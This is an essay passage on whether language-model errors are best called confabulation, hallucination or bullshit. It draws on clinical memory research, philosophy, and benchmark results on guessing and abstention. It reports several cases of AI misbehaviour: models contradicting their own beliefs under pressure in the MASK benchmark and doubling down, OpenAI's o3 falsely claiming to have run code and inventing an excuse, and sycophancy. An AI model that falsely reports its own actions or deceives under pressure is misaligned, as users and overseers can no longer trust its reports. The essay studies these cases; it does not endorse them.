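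A model can also answer consistently without holding a belief. If a model knows nothing about a yes-or-no question but says "yes" 80% of the time, the chance that it gives the same answer three times is 0.8³ + 0.2³, or 52%. If the indirect questions were equally easy to match by luck, the chance of five matching answers would be 0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵, or about 33%. Ren and colleagues found that larger models pass the consistency checks more often, and they take this as support for studying models' beliefs. The finding gives some support, but something with no beliefs, such as a printed timetable, can also be perfectly consistent.

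In their test, Ren and colleagues assumed intent to deceive rather than measuring it. They wrote scenarios in which a false statement could plausibly mislead somebody, then looked for contradictions. They checked their labels by asking GPT-4o a follow-up question designed to remove the pressure and let it admit to having lied. Its replies agreed with the labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. But a model that has learned a fact can recognize that its earlier statement was false without any record of having decided to mislead. Claude's schoolbook account of adding 36 and 59, which didn't match how it computed the sum, is a good reason not to treat such admissions as memories.

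Some of the prompts test whether a model sticks to a falsehood it has already produced. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), a later paper using the benchmark, lists this category as "Doubling Down". This behavior can look just like secondary confabulation. The neutral questions help to tell them apart, because a model that gives the right answer when it isn't under pressure is unlike Henry, who had no better answer to give. The same method could be used on the o3 model that claimed to have run code on a laptop. If o3 said in a new conversation that it had no laptop, its excuses would look less like sincere mistakes.

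### If language models have no beliefs

A model without beliefs can't be sincere or insincere. Premise 2 of the argument fails, and premise 5 is true of such a model only in the way it is true of the timetable.

In 2024, the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater proposed calling the output of language models "bullshit". They distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth, from hard bullshit, which also involves an intention to deceive. According to *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post that questions whether Frankfurt's category suits a language model, the three philosophers hold that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. This claim is easy to defend because it doesn't require ChatGPT to have any intentions. Without intentions, ChatGPT doesn't intend to tell the truth, and any intentions it does have may be directed at producing convincing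 text, whether true or false.

The argument is weak because it is so easy to make, since even a stone is indifferent to the truth. A chatbot differs from a stone because it produces text that looks like assertion, so "soft bullshit" means little more than assertion-like text produced without concern for truth. The label also covers correct answers, so it may be a fair warning to check everything, but it doesn't help anyone predict which answers will be wrong.

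Post-training also complicates the charge of indifference. After training like Llama 3's, whether a model answers depends partly on whether it has the fact, so it is somewhat sensitive to the truth, though this isn't the same as caring about it. Hilarius Bookbinder, a pseudonymous newsletter writer, objects in the post *Hallucination, bullshit, confabulation* that models contain facts and are too systematic to be producing mere bullshit. He prefers "confabulation" because he thinks their errors fill gaps between pieces of data. His objection is reasonable, though a skilled bullshitter can also know a lot. His case for "confabulation" relies on the disputed gap-filling account.

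#### Is the output even meaningful?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that a speaker's intentions help to determine what her words mean and that language models lack the right intentions. In their example, Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks she sees the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would still judge that Sita said something false, so her intention seems to have determined what "bat" meant. If a model produced the same sentence with no intention, there would be no fact about which kind of bat the word meant.

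One reply is that a model can borrow its meanings from the people who wrote its training text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people sometimes do this. If Sita overhears the sentence and repeats it without knowing which sense of "bat" the speaker meant, her report takes its meaning from the speaker. But they think such cases are rare for ambiguous words, and that Sita ordinarily has to mean one sense or the other.

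Their example is convincing about Sita, but the conclusion about models is awkward because a meaningless sentence can't be false. If a chatbot tells a doctor that sotorasib targets the G12D form of KRAS, we would have to say that the doctor formed a false belief after reading something neither true nor false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye do try to explain why the outputs seem meaningful and can give people knowledge. Even so, for checking answers, it is simpler to say that the sentence has its ordinary public meaning and is wrong.

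In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) accepts that chatbot outputs are literally meaningless but argues that users treat them as meaningful in a game of make-believe. People can learn real facts from such games. If someone says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, the listener imagines Italy as a boot and learns where the town is. Mallory uses the same idea to explain how people responded to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, had a secretary who knew it was only a program but still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it, and he worried that users were deluded. Mallory thinks she was imagining a listener without believing there was one.

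On this account, a chatbot asserts things only within a game of make-believe, so it could confabulate only within that game. But the game doesn't determine which of the seven speakers a user should imagine, since the same false citation could come from an imaginary liar, guesser or confabulator. Make-believe also doesn't fit the case of lawyers who put a chatbot's invented cases in a brief very well. Mallory allows that some users are deluded, but these lawyers may simply have trusted an unreliable source.

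Mallory also cites the philosopher Bernard Williams, who argued that only someone able to assert insincerely can assert sincerely. HW passes this test if he can still tell an ordinary lie about something else. In MASK, models say one thing under pressure and another when asked neutrally. Williams would probably not have accepted this as showing that models pass the test, because he thought insincerity requires a decision to say something other than what one believes, and two prompts can produce two answers without any decision.

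### Confabulation without belief

Describing only what the output does avoids the question of belief. Sariyar (2026), in *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts*, rejects "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit" because all three attribute perception, agency or attitudes to a system that has none. He describes a model as supplying what a competent participant would plausibly contribute next. A user who needs a tactful refusal email gets a usable draft, and if it is too blunt, she changes the instructions instead of blaming the model. This account explains why people find models helpful even when they don't trust them. Sariyar also warns that people may accept text because it lets them carry on, instead of asking whether there are good grounds for it.

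Sariyar would drop the word "confabulation", but his approach suggests a way to redefine it. An output could count as a confabulation if it is phrased as an assertion, comes from a process that is unreliable for questions of that kind, carries no warning, and was not selected because it misleads. Researchers can test most of these conditions without deciding whether a model has a mind. The last is the hardest to test, since training that rewards convincing answers might favour misleading ones without anyone intending it.

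This definition doesn't distinguish the confabulator from several of the other speakers, because it would also cover an unacknowledged guess and much soft bullshit. It removes sincerity too, which was the reason for calling HW's statement a confabulation and not a lie. We could still say that the model hadn't lied, but we could no longer infer anything from that about its attitude to what it had said.

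Knowing what someone believes also helps us predict what they will do. If a patient believes that she has an appointment, we can expect her to look for her coat. The functional definition doesn't allow such predictions, because a model might state a falsehood once and never use it again. Researchers could recover some of this predictive power by also testing later behaviour. If a software agent falsely reports that a file exists, they could check whether it then tries to open the file or plans around it. An agent that did so would be relying on its false statement, much as Schnider's patients rely on theirs, whether or not "belief" is the right word.

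## Where the comparison with patients fails

If the definition of confabulation didn't require belief, the word could apply to models, but that wouldn't explain why engineers should borrow a medical word. Pantsar and Fabry think they shouldn't. They treat "confabulation" as a metaphor, which uses something people understand (the source) to explain something they understand less well (the target). They say a metaphor can fail because the source and target are too different, because nobody can say which parts of one correspond to which parts of the other, or because the source is unclear. Their example of the last problem is "life is hell", since many people understand life better than hell.

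### Three objections to the word

Pantsar and Fabry object that "confabulation" has no settled meaning and so can't clarify anything about chatbots. Researchers apply the term to false memories, to denials of blindness and to the explanations that healthy people give for their decisions, and they disagree about what these have in common.

Writers can avoid the problem by saying which definition they mean. Pantsar and Fabry grant, in discussing Benj Edwards, that limiting the word to false memories would remove the ambiguity. Some cases are also clear even though others are disputed. Clinicians may argue about whether a patient who says "Tuesday" and happens to be right is confabulating, but HW's answer of four months is a standard example. The objection does apply to much of the AI literature, where the same wrong answer about sotorasib is a confabulation under one paper's definition but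 not under another's.

Their next objection applies to the narrower definition, under which confabulating means seeming to remember an event from one's own past that never happened. A chatbot can't do this, they argue, because it has no personal past.

This is true of the most common kind of confabulation, which concerns the patient's own life. But some Geneva patients gave false answers about general knowledge, and Gilboa's patients distorted fairy tales and Bible stories. A model's false answer about a drug or a film is much closer to these errors. Pantsar and Fabry consider a broad definition, which they find too vague, and a narrow one, which excludes chatbots. A definition that covers false recall of both facts and events falls between the two.

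They also argue that confabulation has a purpose. People confabulate, mostly without realising it, to make sense of events that matter to them and to explain themselves to others, and there is no evidence that chatbots do either. The argument fits Laura, whose story about a morning at the office let her see herself as capable. It doesn't fit HW's four months, which Moscovitch thinks served no purpose, and Hirstein's six conditions don't include a purpose. A chatbot can therefore confabulate without one, although the lack of a purpose matters a good deal to how people should respond.

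Pantsar and Fabry prefer plain words such as "inaccurate" and "wrong", and for most purposes they are right. A doctor who reads that sotorasib targets the G12D form of KRAS mainly needs to know that the statement is wrong. But "wrong" doesn't distinguish a guess from a common misconception, and it doesn't apply to a guess that happens to be correct. "Ungrounded" and "arbitrary" make these distinctions without implying a comparison with patients, so "confabulation" is only worth keeping if the clinical research adds something.

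The term "confabulation" may be becoming less popular. Pantsar and Fabry's 2024 abstract listed hallucinating, confabulating and bullshitting as the most popular metaphors, but the abstract of the version they published in the journal *Synthese* in 2026 lists only hallucinating and bullshitting.

### Similar behaviour, different mechanisms

De Boer and colleagues (June 2026) accept the comparison as a description of behaviour. In their view, people and models both fill gaps, tend to produce coherent stories, and do badly with leading questions. Their human example is an eyewitness who "remembers" broken glass after an interviewer asks how fast the cars were going when they smashed into each other. Their example for models is the prompt "Explain why vaccines cause autism", whose false assumption makes a confident false reply more likely.

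The witness may go on remembering broken glass. But the prompt doesn't alter the model's parameters, so it won't affect the answer to a neutral question in a new conversation unless the system has saved a note about the old one.

De Boer and colleagues reject the comparison of mechanisms. They attribute human confabulation to a conscious person's failure to trace where a memory came from, place it in time or monitor it. A language model predicts tokens from patterns in its training text, and they argue that it has no memory for events and no executive control.

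The behavioural half of this view overstates the similarity between people and models. Gap-filling is one of the less well-supported parts of the clinical account, since most Geneva patients never offered an explanation for a made-up item. If people and models are alike mainly because both fill gaps, they may not be very alike even in behaviour. The mechanistic half is more convincing, although de Boer and colleagues make it less clear by describing brains and models as "inference systems operating under uncertainty", which is broad enough to include weather forecasting.

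They do usefully exclude errors that a model repeats from its training text, and call the model misinformed in those cases. Such errors wouldn't count as confabulations under Bernecker's theory either.

### A lost check and a missing one

De Boer and colleagues describe an "editor" in human memory that checks whether a retrieved memory fits with other memories, with what the person has just said and with the task. This is a looser version of the checks that Schnider and Moscovitch propose. Whatever the right description is, most patients had a working check before their injury, so a doctor can compare a patient with how he was before it. The Geneva patients who stopped confabulating also returned to normal scores on the picture task.

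Unlike a patient, a language model has no earlier healthy state. Pantsar and Fabry point out that its false answers are unlikely to be bugs, because developers have built a system that is right most of the time, not always. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that ordinary training would produce some false statements even if the training text contained none.

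Their proof turns the model into a judge of statements. Take a mixture in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are plausible errors chosen at random. Count the model as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors. If m is the share of statements the model misjudges and V is the number of valid statements, then

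rate of false output ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

Here δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after the first stage of training.

Suppose the statements are birthdays that never appear in the training text. The model can't do better than chance at judging them, so m is about 0.5. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is about 0.003. The bound is then close to 1, so a model that states such birthdays will nearly always get them wrong, as you would expect from guessing among 365 dates. The formula is more useful for facts that a model has partly learned, where the result is less obvious.

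Kalai and colleagues also connect the error rate to how often facts appear. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a text is a standard estimate of the share missing from it. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Spelling, unlike birthdays, follows patterns, so a model can spell a person's name correctly and still invent her date of birth.

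The bound shows that a model can hallucinate without being damaged. A missing fact and a training method that favours likely text are enough, whereas even severe amnesia doesn't make most patients act on a false belief. The bound doesn't prove that hallucination is inevitable, because a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no false statements.

The contrast between patients, who lost a check, and models, which never had one, has limits. Meta gave Llama 3 something like a check by training it to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong, and Ferrando and colleagues took one away from a Gemma model by removing its unknown-name direction. That experiment is a fair counterpart to a lesion, but it doesn't explain ordinary false answers, because nobody removes a direction from the models people use every day. De Boer and colleagues also overstate the contrast when they describe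 models as having no built-in awareness of whether their output is true. The models Nguyen and colleagues studied contained information about which questions were unanswerable, but their answers often didn't reflect it.

### When guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues compare a hallucinating model to a student taking an exam, not to a patient. A student who doesn't know an answer may write something plausible because a blank earns nothing. Most tests of language models work the same way, giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

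Let p be the chance that the model's best answer is right. The expected score is then

- for answering, p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p
- for "I don't know", 0

If a wrong answer scores zero, the same as no answer, guessing can't lower a model's score, and it raises the expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point. Over many thousands of such questions, it would outscore an otherwise identical model that admits ignorance.

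Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers. The test would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and would deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. The expected score for answering becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when the model's chance of being right is above the stated threshold.

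If t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3.) For a model that is 60% confident, the expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should decline. Under the usual scoring, the expected score is 0.6 points, so the model should answer.

Kalai and colleagues call their proof trivial, but whether the incentive explains the behaviour of real models is an empirical question. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its grading guide a decent answer containing a hallucination might still score higher. Developers who compete on benchmark scores therefore probably end up with models that guess. A stronger test would be to train two copies of a model, changing only the scoring, and compare their false answers.

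Confabulating patients don't fit this explanation well. Nobody rewarded HW for saying four months. An interview may create some pressure to reply, but when Moscovitch's patients failed a memory test, they most often gave no answer, whereas an exam candidate would guess. The student is a better comparison here, though a student who bluffs usually knows that he is bluffing.

### Training a model to decline

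Developers can change how often a model declines to answer, and the effect on its error rate can be large. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, each with a single right answer. The older model, o4-mini, declined 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong.

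An accuracy table would rank o4-mini slightly above gpt-5-thinking-mini, even though o4-mini gave almost three times as many false answers. When gpt-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was right 46% of the time (22 out of 48), compared with 24% for o4-mini. This is a big improvement, but a user who believed every answer it gave would still be wrong more often than right. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training a model to abstain.

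In November 2025, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis introduced *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three of the models it tested were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. The benchmark's main score runs from −100 to 100. Right answers raise it, wrong answers lower it, and refusals don't count. The best model at launch scored 4.8, and by September 2026 the leader, GPT-6 Astra, scored 44.

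In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score, at 54, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest "hallucination rate", at 4%, followed by Carbon at 11%. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, so later scores aren't comparable with these.

That rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including refusals. The overall score is the share of questions answered correctly minus the share answered wrongly. If r is the share Carbon gets right, its rate of 11% and score of 54 imply r − 0.11(1 − r) = 0.54, so it gets about 59% of questions right and only about 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68% right and has an overall score of 46, so it gets about 22% wrong.

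Kalai and colleagues' penalties change which of these models looks better. The table gives the total score on 100 questions. The OpenAI models took a different test from the other two, so scores can only be compared within each pair. The figures for Carbon are rounded estimates.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No penalty | 1 point per mistake (t = 0.5) | 3 points per mistake (t = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
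| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 59 | 54 | 45 |

In both pairs, the model that guesses more scores higher only if wrong answers carry no penalty. With the 3-point penalty, both OpenAI models would have scored higher by declining every question. The comparison is a little unfair because nobody told the models about these penalties, and doing so might have led them to decline more often.

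A cautious model can also give fewer correct answers. Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon* reports that, on the benchmark's first version, Argon had a hallucination rate of 15% and answered 51% of questions correctly, while GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% and answered 63% correctly. (Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* puts Astra's hallucination rate at 54%.) Argon may have declined questions it could have answered correctly, or it may have been able to answer fewer. Its hallucination rate fell from 15% to 4% between versions of the benchmark, but this doesn't show that Argon improved, because the questions changed.

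A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge either. The lowest rate on the September page, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that must have given almost no wrong answers to questions beyond its knowledge. OpenAI similarly points out that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, while a model with a little knowledge of it has to work out whether that is enough to answer.

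Even one line in the prompt can have a large effect on a language model's errors. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, persistent errors made up a much smaller share of the total when one of the instructions allowed the model to answer "I don't know". Doctors have no equally simple way to restore patients' awareness of a paralysis, as cold water and video have worked in very few cases.

### Holding to a story and giving way

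Patients often, but not always, persist in a false claim when faced with evidence against it. HW stuck to his answer of four months after the interviewer cited his records. Some patients with anosognosia deny a paralysis that the examiner has just demonstrated, though others admit it after the demonstration.

Chatbots often do the reverse. Pantsar and Fabry mention that ChatGPT tends to apologise when a user points out a mistake. The apology may not mean that the model has recognised its mistake, since it might apologise just as readily for a correct answer.

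Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong, and it withdraws 80% of the wrong ones when a user objects. If it also withdraws 70% of the right ones, the chance that a withdrawn answer was wrong is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.7), or 53%, so a withdrawal is almost no evidence of an error. If it withdraws only 10% of the right ones, the chance rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. A figure for how often models "admit mistakes" therefore means little unless we also know how often they abandon correct answers.

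Two results from 2025 bear on how easily models give in. In the MASK benchmark, models under pressure often contradicted the answers they gave when asked neutrally. The pressure came from the task, not from someone disputing an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, given a user's answer to a multiplication problem, worked backwards from that answer instead of checking it.

There are clear exceptions. OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run a program that it had never run, then defended the claim by inventing a copying mistake. In Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, GPT-4.1 hardly lowered its estimates of success after repeated failures, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cautious.

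The evidence from 2026 is also mixed. When Kaddour and colleagues told reviewing agents to look for bugs, the agents were confident in fewer of the failed repairs, but still in nearly half of them. Google has published figures on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for Gemini 4 Argon. But according to *Gemini 4 Argon*, in the newsletter thezvi, Google compared Argon with different older models on different measures so that Argon always came out ahead. Figures chosen this way are poor evidence of how often the model is sycophantic.

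These results suggest that models may respond more readily to what a user says than to evidence of their own failures. One possible reason is that a user's objection becomes part of the text the model continues, and agreement is a likely reply, especially if human raters preferred agreeable answers during post-training. None of the results measures how often a user's objection makes a current model drop a right answer compared with a wrong one.

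That text also includes the model's earlier answer, which may explain the exceptions. Once a conversation contains the claim that o3 ran a program, an excuse about a copying mistake is a natural continuation. If so, a model can hold to a story or abandon it without ever having believed it. HW's persistence is better evidence of belief, because he kept returning to the four months even though his supporting stories changed and he knew they sounded odd.

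### What users can learn from the clinic

Some clinical habits are useful to anyone who relies on a chatbot, most obviously the habit of ignoring confidence. HW was sure of his four months, and GPT-5.2-Codex's estimated success rate for its repairs was about twice the actual rate.

It also helps to be careful with follow-up questions. HW's interviewer asked reasonable questions, and in reply HW confabulated a divorce and an invalid first marriage. Asking a model to explain or defend a doubtful answer can similarly produce more false claims, and a question that assumes the answer is true makes the problem worse. It is usually better to ask the original question again, in neutral words and in a new conversation. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, with an instruction to reply only if it knew. It gave 3 July or 7 March (the format is ambiguous),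 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong. Answers that vary like this are a good reason to suspect guessing, though answers that agree could still repeat a common misconception.

Outside records are the best protection in both settings. Hospital records showed how long HW had been married, even if they didn't persuade him, and a court database can show whether a case exists. Giving a model a search engine helps, but Kalai and colleagues note that the usual scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. A user who needs to rely on a cited source should therefore open it.

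Other clinical lessons are misleading when applied to chatbots. Someone caring for a confabulating patient learns to doubt what the patient says about yesterday, but can often trust what he says about the capital of France. A chatbot user should worry most about rare facts, such as an obscure mayor's date of birth or the details of a minor court case, whether or not they concern anyone's personal life.

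Doctors and families also have reasons to be gentle. If Bortolotti is right, correcting a harmless story can make a patient less confident and less willing to talk. There is no evidence that a chatbot has a self-image to protect, so a user can correct it bluntly. Its apology isn't equivalent to a patient's recovery, though, because it may repeat the error in the next conversation. A patient who watches a video and accepts that her arm is paralysed may still accept it a week later.

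De Boer and colleagues also propose borrowing from therapy. Therapists teach patients with hallucinations to ask "Does this make sense?" and whether other people perceive the same thing. De Boer and colleagues match the first question with consistency checks within a model, and the second with several models that criticise one another. These may be good ideas, but the questions' success with patients is not evidence that the checks work in software. Asking a model whether its answer makes sense may only lead it to abandon the answer, and models trained on similar text may make the same mistake.

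The comparison can also mislead people about who is responsible for a model's errors. Pantsar and Fabry suspect that companies like the word "hallucination" partly because it hides a weakness in their product. "Confabulation" could hide that weakness even better, because it suggests an innocent speaker with an injury he didn't choose. Developers decide whether training rewards a model for guessing or for admitting ignorance.
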